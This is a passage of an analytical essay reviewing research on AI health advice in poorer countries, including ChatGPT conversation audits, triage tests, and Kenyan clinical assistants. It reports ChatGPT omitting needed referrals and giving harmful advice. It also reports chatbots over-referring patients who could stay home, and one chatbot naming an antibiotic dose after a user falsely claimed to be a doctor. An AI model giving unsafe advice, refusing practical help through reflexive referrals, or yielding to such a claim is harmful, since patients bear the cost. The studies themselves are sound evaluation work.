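*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* is based on conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The World Bank classes Brazil as upper-middle-income and the other three as lower-middle-income, so all four are richer than Malawi, which is a low-income country.

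### The donated conversations

Between December 2025 and February 2026, 1,252 people gave the researchers their complete ChatGPT histories for pay, along with their age and gender. They came from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The histories contained 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. Of these, 15,555 from 754 users were about health.

General health information was the most common subject in every country. Questions about symptoms, test results or a particular illness made up roughly another third. Some users were asking for someone else, such as a parent with a feverish child. In Nigeria, 11% of health conversations by women concerned a dependant, compared with 1% of those by men. The gap was smaller in Brazil and Pakistan, and India had none.

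Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored ChatGPT's replies using a rubric taken almost unchanged from *Safe for Whom?*. It rated how likely each reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how good the safeguards (warnings and advice to seek help) were. It then gave the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") or lower.

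About one in five conversations was high-risk: 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The median conversation scored 6, so most of the advice looked safe. Conversations closest to a doctor's work were riskier. Between 40% and 48% of those about a particular illness and its care were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

These are shares of conversations, not of replies, so longer conversations will look less safe even if each reply is just as good. If 5% of replies are high-risk and they occur at random, a conversation with five replies has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with ten replies has a 40% chance.

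### Rescoring with the user's history

Users had often revealed a chronic illness, a medicine or a family problem in earlier conversations. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers had a model compile a profile from this history, and Gemini then rescored the same replies using the profile. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk. In one of these, ChatGPT had recommended heavy weight training to a user whose profile showed past surgery on the small intestine.

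Part of the rise could come from the new instructions, which allowed Gemini to take off a point for users with many difficulties. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, whose definitions had not changed, and all three also got worse. This suggests that the new instructions don't explain the whole rise, though the same model produced every rating.

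The rescoring doesn't test the prediction about supplied context, because only the judge received the profile. ChatGPT's replies stayed the same, and it may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it wrote them. *Safe for Whom?* comes closer to a test by adding one, three or five facts about the user to questions for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most vulnerable users, the average safety score rose only from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. Like the biographies in the MIT study, these facts described the person but left out what care they could get.

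### Missing referrals

The researchers sampled 100 health conversations from each country. Of these 400, 128 were high-risk, and one of the two researchers read those and recorded the faults. A conversation could have more than one fault. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of the high-risk conversations. In 56, it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. This fault appeared in 61% of the high-risk Indian conversations but only 19% of the Nigerian ones.

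Some of ChatGPT's answers were alarming. It offered to plan a severely malnourished user's diet without suggesting they see a doctor. It listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion, and recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia. It also advised against testing a baby who had been exposed to tuberculosis for the disease.

This is the reverse of the earlier referral-rate example, in which a default set mainly for rich users sent too many poor users to professionals. It is also not what one would expect from OpenAI's written rule on licensed advice. The problem seems to have grown as the models improved in other ways. Among conversations that a single model handled, the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries:

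| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 only in India and Nigeria, but their figures for Brazil and Pakistan are also lower. The GPT-5.2 figures are the least reliable in the table because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. All of these models are now out of date.

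The rise doesn't seem to come from a change in what people asked or who was asking. It remained after adjusting for subject and country. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1. The paper suggests that newer models refuse less, answer more and keep people talking for longer. Longer conversations would automatically raise the share, because one bad reply is enough to make a conversation high-risk.

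The smaller "mini" models did worse than the full versions. Depending on the country, 30% to 41% of GPT-5-mini's answers were high-risk, compared with 19% to 24% of GPT-5's. If people who can't afford a subscription get the smaller models more often, they also get high-risk advice more often.

The study has no comparison group from a rich country, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT serves Nigerians worse than Americans. ChatGPT may leave out referrals just as often for Americans. The users were also a convenience sample of people who were comfortable enough online to earn money there and willing to sell their chat histories. In India and Pakistan, most were young men. The sample probably doesn't include people such as farmers who share a phone with several relatives. The researchers didn't track users' health, so the scores are only Gemini's ratings of risk, and nobody knows how many users followed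 the advice.

### How the rubric treats referrals

As with HealthBench, the result depends on what the rubric rewards. Its example of advice with a negligible likelihood of harm is "recommending professional consultation". Safeguards count as weak when a reply gives no professional guidance to a user who clearly needs it. Both criteria make sense if the user can reach a professional.

ChatGPT might give the Malawian parent sound advice about fluids, paracetamol and malaria but never mention the health centre. If Gemini would otherwise score this reply 4 out of 7 but rates the safeguards as weak and the risk as at least moderate, it must subtract one or two points under the rubric, which makes the reply high-risk. A reply of only "see a doctor today" matches the rubric's example of negligible risk but gives the parent nothing to do overnight.

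The rubric can therefore detect too few referrals, but it is poor at detecting too many. The low-risk conversations could include many in which ChatGPT sent people to doctors they had no way of seeing. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes isn't cautious enough, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether ChatGPT is also too cautious.

When Gemini had a user's profile, it was instructed to consider whether money or location created barriers for that user. But the definitions of good and bad safeguards stayed the same, and the profile included barriers only if the user had mentioned them. *Safe for Whom?* developed its rubric with user profiles written by professionals living in the United States and didn't check its model judge against experts.

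The objection explains only part of the result. At least 72 of the 128 high-risk conversations had only faults other than a missing referral. If the sample is typical, dismissing every case with a missing referral would lower the high-risk share from about 22% to 12%. Dismissing them all would go too far, because some of those users clearly needed care. A person with severe anaemia, for example, needs treatment however far away the hospital is.

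### When a referral is worth the journey

A simple calculation shows how the value of a referral depends on access. The numbers are invented. Let *a* be the chance that a family that sets out reaches good care, and *G* the benefit of that care. Let *c* be the cost of trying, including the fare, the lost day's work and the strain on a sick child. Finally, let *H* be the benefit of careful treatment at home. Telling the family to go, and nothing else, is better than home care alone when

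a × G − c > H

With G = 10, c = 1 and H = 4, the chance of reaching good care has to be above 0.5. If a harder journey raises c to 3, that chance has to be above 0.7. So the same advice can be right for a family in Lagos and wrong for a family in a remote village whose child has the same illness.

The number of doctors gives a rough idea of how much access varies. The OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* reports an average of 3.9 practising doctors per 1,000 people in its member countries, most of which are rich. The data website Intelpoint puts Africa's average at 0.26 per 1,000. The figure for sub-Saharan Africa must be close to that, since most Africans live there. IndexMundi's *Low income* page, which republishes World Health Organization data, gives 0.32 per 1,000 for low-income countries in 2017.

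A thirteenfold gap in doctors per person doesn't mean that a family in sub-Saharan Africa is thirteen times less likely to reach good care. Nurses and clinical officers treat many patients there, which improves access. But doctors tend to work in cities, so the average overstates how many doctors a village has.

Reaching a clinic doesn't guarantee good care, either. *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which healthy people trained to act as patients visited primary care providers in countries such as China, India and Kenya. The providers made the right diagnosis in only 12 to 52% of visits. If a family has an 80% chance of finding the clinic open and staffed, and the provider gets the diagnosis right half the time, *a* is 0.4.

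Si and colleagues used the same method on ChatGPT in August 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They told it to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country and presented nine common diseases three times each. ChatGPT included the right diagnosis in 20 of the 27 trials and an appropriate medicine in 22. But in 23 trials (85%) it also suggested an unnecessary or harmful medicine, compared with 28 to 64% for providers in the earlier studies.

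The model is long obsolete, and the comparison with providers is indirect. ChatGPT did better on noncommunicable diseases than on infectious ones, which fits the crop theory. Si and colleagues suggest that it may have had more training text about noncommunicable diseases, but nine diseases are too few to settle that.

### Home care with danger signs

A good reply can usually combine home care with a referral by explaining how to treat the child at home, listing danger signs, and telling the parent to leave for the clinic if any appear.

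To put a value on this, suppose that one sick child in five will develop danger signs, and that good care is better than home care only for those children. Good care is worth 6 points more than home care on average (10 minus 4). All of that benefit goes to a fifth of the children, so it is worth 30 points to each of them. The value of the combined advice is then

H + 0.2 × (30a − c) = 4 + 6a − 0.2c

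| Chance of reaching good care (a) | Cost of trying (c) | Referral alone | Home care alone | Home care, then referral if danger signs appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 8.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 4.6 |

The combined advice does best in every row. It spares four in five families the journey that referral alone would require, and still gives the child some treatment if the family never reaches a clinic. It also gives the sickest children a chance of better care than they would get at home.

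The calculation assumes that parents notice every danger sign and arrive in time. If that happens for only 70% of the seriously ill children, the combined advice in the first row, which might describe Boston, is worth about 7.9, less than the 8.5 from going straight to a doctor. In the second row it is worth about 6.0, still well above the 4 from going straight to a doctor. Sending everyone to a doctor can therefore be a sensible default where care is close but a bad one where it isn't, which is how a mismatch would arise.

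Distance also affects which signs should prompt a trip to a health centre. A family three hours away has to leave earlier in the illness than one ten minutes away. In a malarial area, fever is itself a reason to go.

The combined advice would probably score well on the four-country study's rubric, which gives its highest safeguard rating to replies with specific thresholds and plans for several outcomes. A developer could use the rubric to train a model to give such advice.

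### The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health

An American test of ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched within ChatGPT in January 2026, provides direct evidence of excessive caution. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. For each version, the service had to advise staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

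ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. When the case described only symptoms and history, without test results or vital signs, this rose to 95% (61 of 64 answers). That is worrying for low-income settings, where someone asking a chatbot about a sore throat is unlikely to have laboratory results. The test was written for Americans, so the caution looks general rather than specific to poorer countries, but an unnecessary visit would be a greater burden where the doctor is far away.

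News coverage focused on the opposite error, in which ChatGPT Health told patients who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made this error in 52% of answers about emergencies, but that figure comes from only 64 answers about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned the same asthma attack. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

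Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) explains that half of the versions mentioned a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport. The barrier made no significant difference to how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. That may be correct, since a stroke is just as urgent for someone without a car. The rest of the advice, such as how to reach care and what to do on the way, should change, but a choice between four letters can't show whether it does.

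According to the British doctors' magazine Pulse, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by giving the cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, the models rated 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. The share rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

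Every error in the free answers was advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring classed as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked some of the answers didn't agree that the asthma case was an emergency. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, although the replication didn't include ChatGPT Health.

In 60% of the free answers, the advice was conditional, such as to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom returned. This is close to the combined advice in the calculation, so these models already tend to answer in the right form. But the conditions can assume access to tests that the patient doesn't have. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check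 them. In a village without test strips, the conditions would have to be signs a relative can see, such as vomiting or fast, deep breathing.

The models also asked the patient a question in 37% of the free answers. Asking how far away the nearest clinic is, for example, would bring out context that users don't think to mention. But the test, like most, ended after one reply, so no model could use the patient's answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance so that a test can continue past the first reply.

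### What people in Peru and Argentina wanted

*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held in 2024 with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. Participants made up stories about people with health problems, tried a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and discussed what would help.

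They most often mentioned money, including the cost of medicine, transport and missing work. They also mentioned distance, and clinics without doctors or free appointments. One participant in Lima said that clinics won't see older people who come alone, and that staff ask them whether they have children. A chatbot that tells a 75-year-old in Lima to see a doctor should therefore also suggest taking a son or daughter along. A model couldn't infer this from the user's country alone.

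Peters and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter for asthma to someone whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. They say this advice would feel culturally inappropriate even though the causes are economic and geographical. The earlier test for separating conditions from values clearly puts this example under conditions, because someone from Boston who moved into that house would have no use for the filter either.

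Participants noticed that the chatbot ended every answer by suggesting they see a doctor, but they found this caution easy to get around. One participant in Córdoba told it they were a doctor, and it named an antibiotic and later gave a dose.

Participants wanted something more practical. A group in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, wanted a chatbot that gives first-aid instructions and keeps people calm until they reach qualified care. Others wanted to know where to go, which tests they needed, or what suitable food costs. Several hoped for help during the long wait between appointments. They didn't want a replacement for doctors, and some feared chatbots would be used as an excuse to provide fewer health workers.

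Some participants insisted that a chatbot should never diagnose or prescribe. In the calculation, that restriction does little harm when people are likely to reach good care, but a lot when they are unlikely to. The members of the public in these workshops all had access to local health services. People who live a day's journey from a clinic might choose a different limit.

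## Clinical assistants in Kenya and Rwanda

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The World Bank classes Kenya as a lower-middle-income country. Penda's clinicians use AI Consult, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and comments on the notes they type during a visit. Patients never see it. Unlike the parent in the fever example, its users have medical training. Penda also writes instructions for the model about the clinics, so AI Consult is largely a test of how a model performs when it is given local context. Three studies covering about 51,000 visits found that its advice mostly suits Kenyan clinics and that clinicians who have it make fewer errors, but they did not find that patients recover more often.

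*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a doctor to consult.

### An early version without Kenyan guidelines

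Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the electronic medical record. The software sent the patient's notes, without identifying details, to the model and displayed the reply. The model's instructions were to give advice suited to a primary care physician in an urgent care clinic, but Penda had not yet added Kenya's clinical guidelines.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the system for advice. The doctors judged that 99% of the answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines. GPT-4o must already have learned much of what those guidelines recommend, but the notes also contain clues about the location. In sample notes that Korom and colleagues publish, clinicians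 record whether the patient has travelled to a malaria zone, which suggests a country that has malaria and a city that mostly doesn't. The 2024 review therefore doesn't quite measure default behaviour, though it comes closer than the later studies.

Seven answers failed to fit the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources. In 1,153 of the visits, though, the doctors saw no constraint that required the model to adapt. The seven failures were 2.2% of the other 316 visits. The doctors also found that the diagnostic reasoning in 78 answers (5%) only partly fitted the patient's clinical and social context.

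Some errors depended on local details. The model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but healthy people in Nairobi have slightly lower readings than people at sea level because the air is thinner at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Knowing that the patient was in Kenya would not have prevented this error, because other Kenyan cities, such as Mombasa, are on the coast. In another answer, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

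The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine, and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by them. But 67 of the potentially harmful recommendations (58%) appeared wholly or partly in the clinician's final notes, while clinicians followed, by the study's count, only 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer.

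Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. Such an error stays in the final notes if the clinician changes nothing, and clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

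Agweyu and colleagues cite a parallel study in which Penda's clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when it suggested a drug that they couldn't get or that wasn't in the local protocol. That loss of confidence may help explain why clinicians ignored useful guidance in 362 visits, a quarter of the total. At the rates in the review, a clinician who asked for advice on 400 patients would see about two answers that clearly didn't fit the clinic and about 20 that only partly fitted, which may be enough to make a busy clinician stop reading the advice.

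### Instructions for a Nairobi clinic

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with an automatic check that runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and responds with a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

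Korom and colleagues print the full instructions, with a separate set for each of five stages of a visit. The instructions describe a clinic in Nairobi with clinical officers and refer to guidelines from Kenya's health ministry and the World Health Organization. The treatment instructions give the volume of rehydration fluid for a child of a given weight and the first-choice antibiotics for urinary infections in Kenya. They also state that Zefcolin, a brand sold there, is a cough syrup and not the cephalosporin antibiotic its name might suggest.

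Other lines in the instructions deal with assumptions about which equipment and tests are available. The model should not expect a blood pressure reading for a child under 12, since the clinics have no cuffs small enough. If a patient needs a test that only a larger hospital can do, the model should suggest a referral and not mark the clinician down for failing to order it. Penda kept the norm of testing before treating but limited it to tests that patients can get. Under the instructions, the model should also consider local diseases "without over-indexing on tropical diseases".

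Each set includes worked examples of green, yellow and red answers. In one, a two-year-old has severe dehydration and the clinician has prescribed only paracetamol. The sample answer is a red warning to give fluids through a drip, or by mouth if a drip isn't feasible, and to add zinc. The example shows the model how to offer a fallback when the best treatment may be unavailable.

### Why Penda relaxed the alerts

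In early testing, the tool gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. According to Korom and colleagues, the missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too drastically. Visits are short and notes are brief. Clinicians who get constant warnings also start to ignore them, including the ones that matter. Penda therefore rewrote the instructions so that the model gives a red warning only when a gap in the history could seriously affect the diagnosis or treatment. A missing sexual history, for instance, should not trigger one for a patient with a mild sore throat.

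During the first month of use, Penda also had to stop the tool from calling for tests that its clinics didn't have. A general description of the setting apparently wasn't enough to correct the model's defaults, so staff had to find the unsuitable ones and write instructions against them. This work took months, which weakens the earlier argument that context is easy to supply, but only slightly, because the result is a few pages of text. However, Penda had programmers and a clinical quality team to do the work, and a village health post has neither.

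Adapting a tool to local practice doesn't always improve it. A clinic without a small cuff can't measure a toddler's blood pressure, but a clinician in a hurry can usually ask one more question, so short histories are partly a constraint and partly a habit. Some local habits are bad, such as Kenyan clinicians often prescribing antibiotics that patients don't need, which AI Consult is partly meant to stop. In one case that Korom and colleagues describe, it gave a red warning about metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea, and the clinician removed the drug. Stewart judges a technology by its results, and by that standard, accepting shorter histories was right only if clinicians then paid more attention to the remaining warnings.

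### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random, at 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study of the results, and several of its staff are co-authors. Korom and colleagues collected data on 39,849 visits and had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they too were given context, including a description of the clinics' equipment and of diseases common in Kenya.

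From March, when the main part of the study began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, despite the relaxed alerts. In absolute terms, the published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. The tool therefore prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14.

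The doctors rated the clinicians' notes, which may differ from the care they gave. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in patient histories, may be better record-keeping. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

Much of the benefit seems to have depended on persuading clinicians to heed the warnings. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded warnings but didn't display them.

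All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the quality of their care, though 21 others didn't answer. Some still wanted it to fit Kenya better. One asked Penda to add locally available drugs and treatments suited to clinics with few resources. Another wanted Kenyan guidelines and had run into problems with meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. The treatment instructions give detailed guidance on dehydration and urinary infections but not on those three conditions. This is only one clinician's comment, but it is consistent with the idea that supplied context corrects the model mainly on the subjects it covers.

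Patients didn't clearly do better. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek further care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a medicine, whether or not they need it. A tool that cuts unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

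### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of whether the tool helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family doctors judged each case, counting treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

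The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinician didn't (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. A large increase in failures is unlikely, however. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

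The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours having it. This can happen when the two groups of patients are spread differently across clinics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two clinics and that treatment fails more often at Clinic A, perhaps because its patients are sicker:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
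| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic. But 60% of patients with the tool go to Clinic A, where failures are more common, compared with 30% of patients without it, so the combined figures make the tool look slightly harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

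Random assignment didn't prevent such an imbalance in the trial, because the researchers assigned about a hundred clinicians rather than thousands of patients, and the clinicians worked in different places and saw different numbers of people. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group. The Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%, respectively. This makes Simpson's paradox a plausible explanation, though the paradox also requires failure rates to have differed between clinics in the right direction. Differences between individual clinicians could have had the same effect.

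The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, as in the invented example. However, the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

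Some of the trial's other results were clearer. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Their patients spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. The share of feverish patients who received antibiotics correctly didn't change. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed only 20% of the warnings in full.

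None of the three studies compared the same model with and without its Kenyan instructions. The two 2025 studies compared AI Consult with no AI, so any benefit came from the combination of the model and its instructions, plus coaching in the first of the two.

### Cases from Kenyan nurses

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five models with 51 Kenyan medical graduates on 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written to reflect the patients they see. Just over half of the graduates had less than a year's experience. Six Kenyan family doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

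OpenAI's o3 model averaged 4.86 out of 5 for how well its answers considered local culture, region and resources, and the clinicians averaged 4.33. This was one of o3's smaller leads. On agreement with medical guidelines, for example, it scored 4.72 and the clinicians 2.86. The clinicians' high score on local conditions meant that o3 could not have led by more than 0.67 points there, so the small lead doesn't show that local conditions are the model's weak point.

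Each model was instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, to give advice suitable for a community nurse there, and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The scores therefore help test the prediction about how models behave when given local context, but not the one about their default behavior. Even for the first prediction, the evidence is incomplete, because the models might have scored almost as well without the instructions.

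The comparison also favoured the models in some ways. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers tend to omit less, and omitting critical information was the clinicians' worst fault. The family doctors could judge only the text, so an answer could get full marks for local fit even if the nurse's clinic had run out of the drug it recommended. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the clinicians' lower scores may reflect sensible adjustments to what patients can get and afford.

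They also summarise a similar study from Rwanda by Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in which the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The World Bank classed Rwanda as a low-income country in 2025, so the result suggests that the models also perform well in a poorer country than Kenya.

The models' scores dropped by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the Rwandan cases were in Kinyarwanda, the country's main language. That was roughly a third of their lead over the clinicians, and they still did better overall. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of language from that of local conditions, because a translated case still describes the same patient in the same clinic. The drop may understate the problem in real consultations, since people often mix languages and dialects, as Mwaniki and colleagues note of Kenya.

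### Epilepsy prescriptions in Uganda

A study of children with epilepsy in Uganda comes closer to comparing a model with and without local context, and it provides the most direct evidence of a rich-country default in any of these medical studies. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model read clinic notes and predicted which drugs the doctor would prescribe. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning traced its errors to Western prescribing habits that ignored local practice. The researchers conclude that the model had the necessary medical knowledge but applied it with the wrong assumptions about the health system.

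Rajesh and colleagues then had the model compile written lessons from the visits of 50 patients, without changing the model itself. One copy of the model proposed prescriptions. A second compared them with the doctor's and suggested a lesson from each case. A third looked for recurring lessons and, in the simpler of two versions, added a rule to the instructions only if at least two visits supported it. Clinicians can read and check the resulting rules.

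With these lessons, the system predicted the doctors' prescriptions better than a model with ordinary instructions. It did so in two separate groups of Ugandan patients, although all the lessons came from the first group. The best version's first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of visits in the first group and 75% in the second. The system can also estimate its confidence and leave uncertain cases to a specialist. In the quarter of cases where it was most confident, it agreed with the doctor 99% of the time.

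A system can agree with the doctor and still produce a poor result for the child. Imitating doctors is fairly safe here because the patients came from referral centres with specialist neurologists, but it would be riskier where local practice is poor. A system trained the same way on Penda's prescriptions might have learned to give metronidazole to toddlers with diarrhoea.

### Fine-tuning on local data

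Developers can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, fine-tuned one model for maternal health and another for vaccination, with opposite results. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared both with the original, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now well out of date. Two Nigerian doctors, both co-authors, rated the models' answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written each answer.

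The maternal health model scored 4.9% higher than the original. The vaccination model scored 5.2% lower, and the doctors flagged five times as many safety concerns in its answers. Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the training data. Clinicians prepared about a third of the maternal health examples, whereas GPT-4o generated about 89% of the vaccination examples from web pages. There were also four times as many maternal health examples, which could also explain some or all of the difference.

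Even the better model's score for relevance to African settings rose only from 3.95 to 4.10, the same gain as for clarity, so fine-tuning may have made it a slightly better medical model in general. Korom and colleagues think capable models may not need fine-tuning to suit a place, since Penda could adapt GPT-4o with instructions alone. Instructions are also easier to fix. If one line causes bad advice, Penda can delete it, but HelpMum would have to find the faulty examples and retrain its vaccination model.

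### Beyond Nairobi's private clinics

Penda's clinics are well suited to a clinical assistant because they are open day and night and have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians can often act on its advice. Even before AI Consult, Penda had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90% with simple automatic reminders and other quality work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that these high standards left less for the tool to improve, and that it might help more in poorer clinics. However, it could be less useful in a clinic that has no laboratory to run the tests it recommends.

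Public hospitals in Bungoma County, a rural area in western Kenya, have tried a different assistant, AIFYA, for newborn babies. It combines a fine-tuned model based on GPT-4 with Kenya's national newborn protocols, and links each recommendation to the relevant page. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports on AIFYA's use for more than 500 babies. Specialists reviewed the assistant's advice in 118 cases and rated 75% of the recommendations correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect.

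AIFYA's protocol references were right 96% of the time, so it sometimes cited the right page and still gave the wrong advice. In the cases with complicated doses, most of the problems concerned extremely premature babies, whose doses depend on small differences in weight. Kuria and colleagues' study had no control group and deliberately included difficult cases, so its 75% isn't comparable with the 99% from Penda's 2024 review. Conditions at the hospitals were harder in one respect, because unreliable internet forced staff to work offline in 35% of sessions.

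The models in all these studies are now old. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o throughout, and o3 dates from 2025. Today's models would probably make fewer medical mistakes and need less instruction about Kenyan guidelines.

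## Farming advice for smallholders

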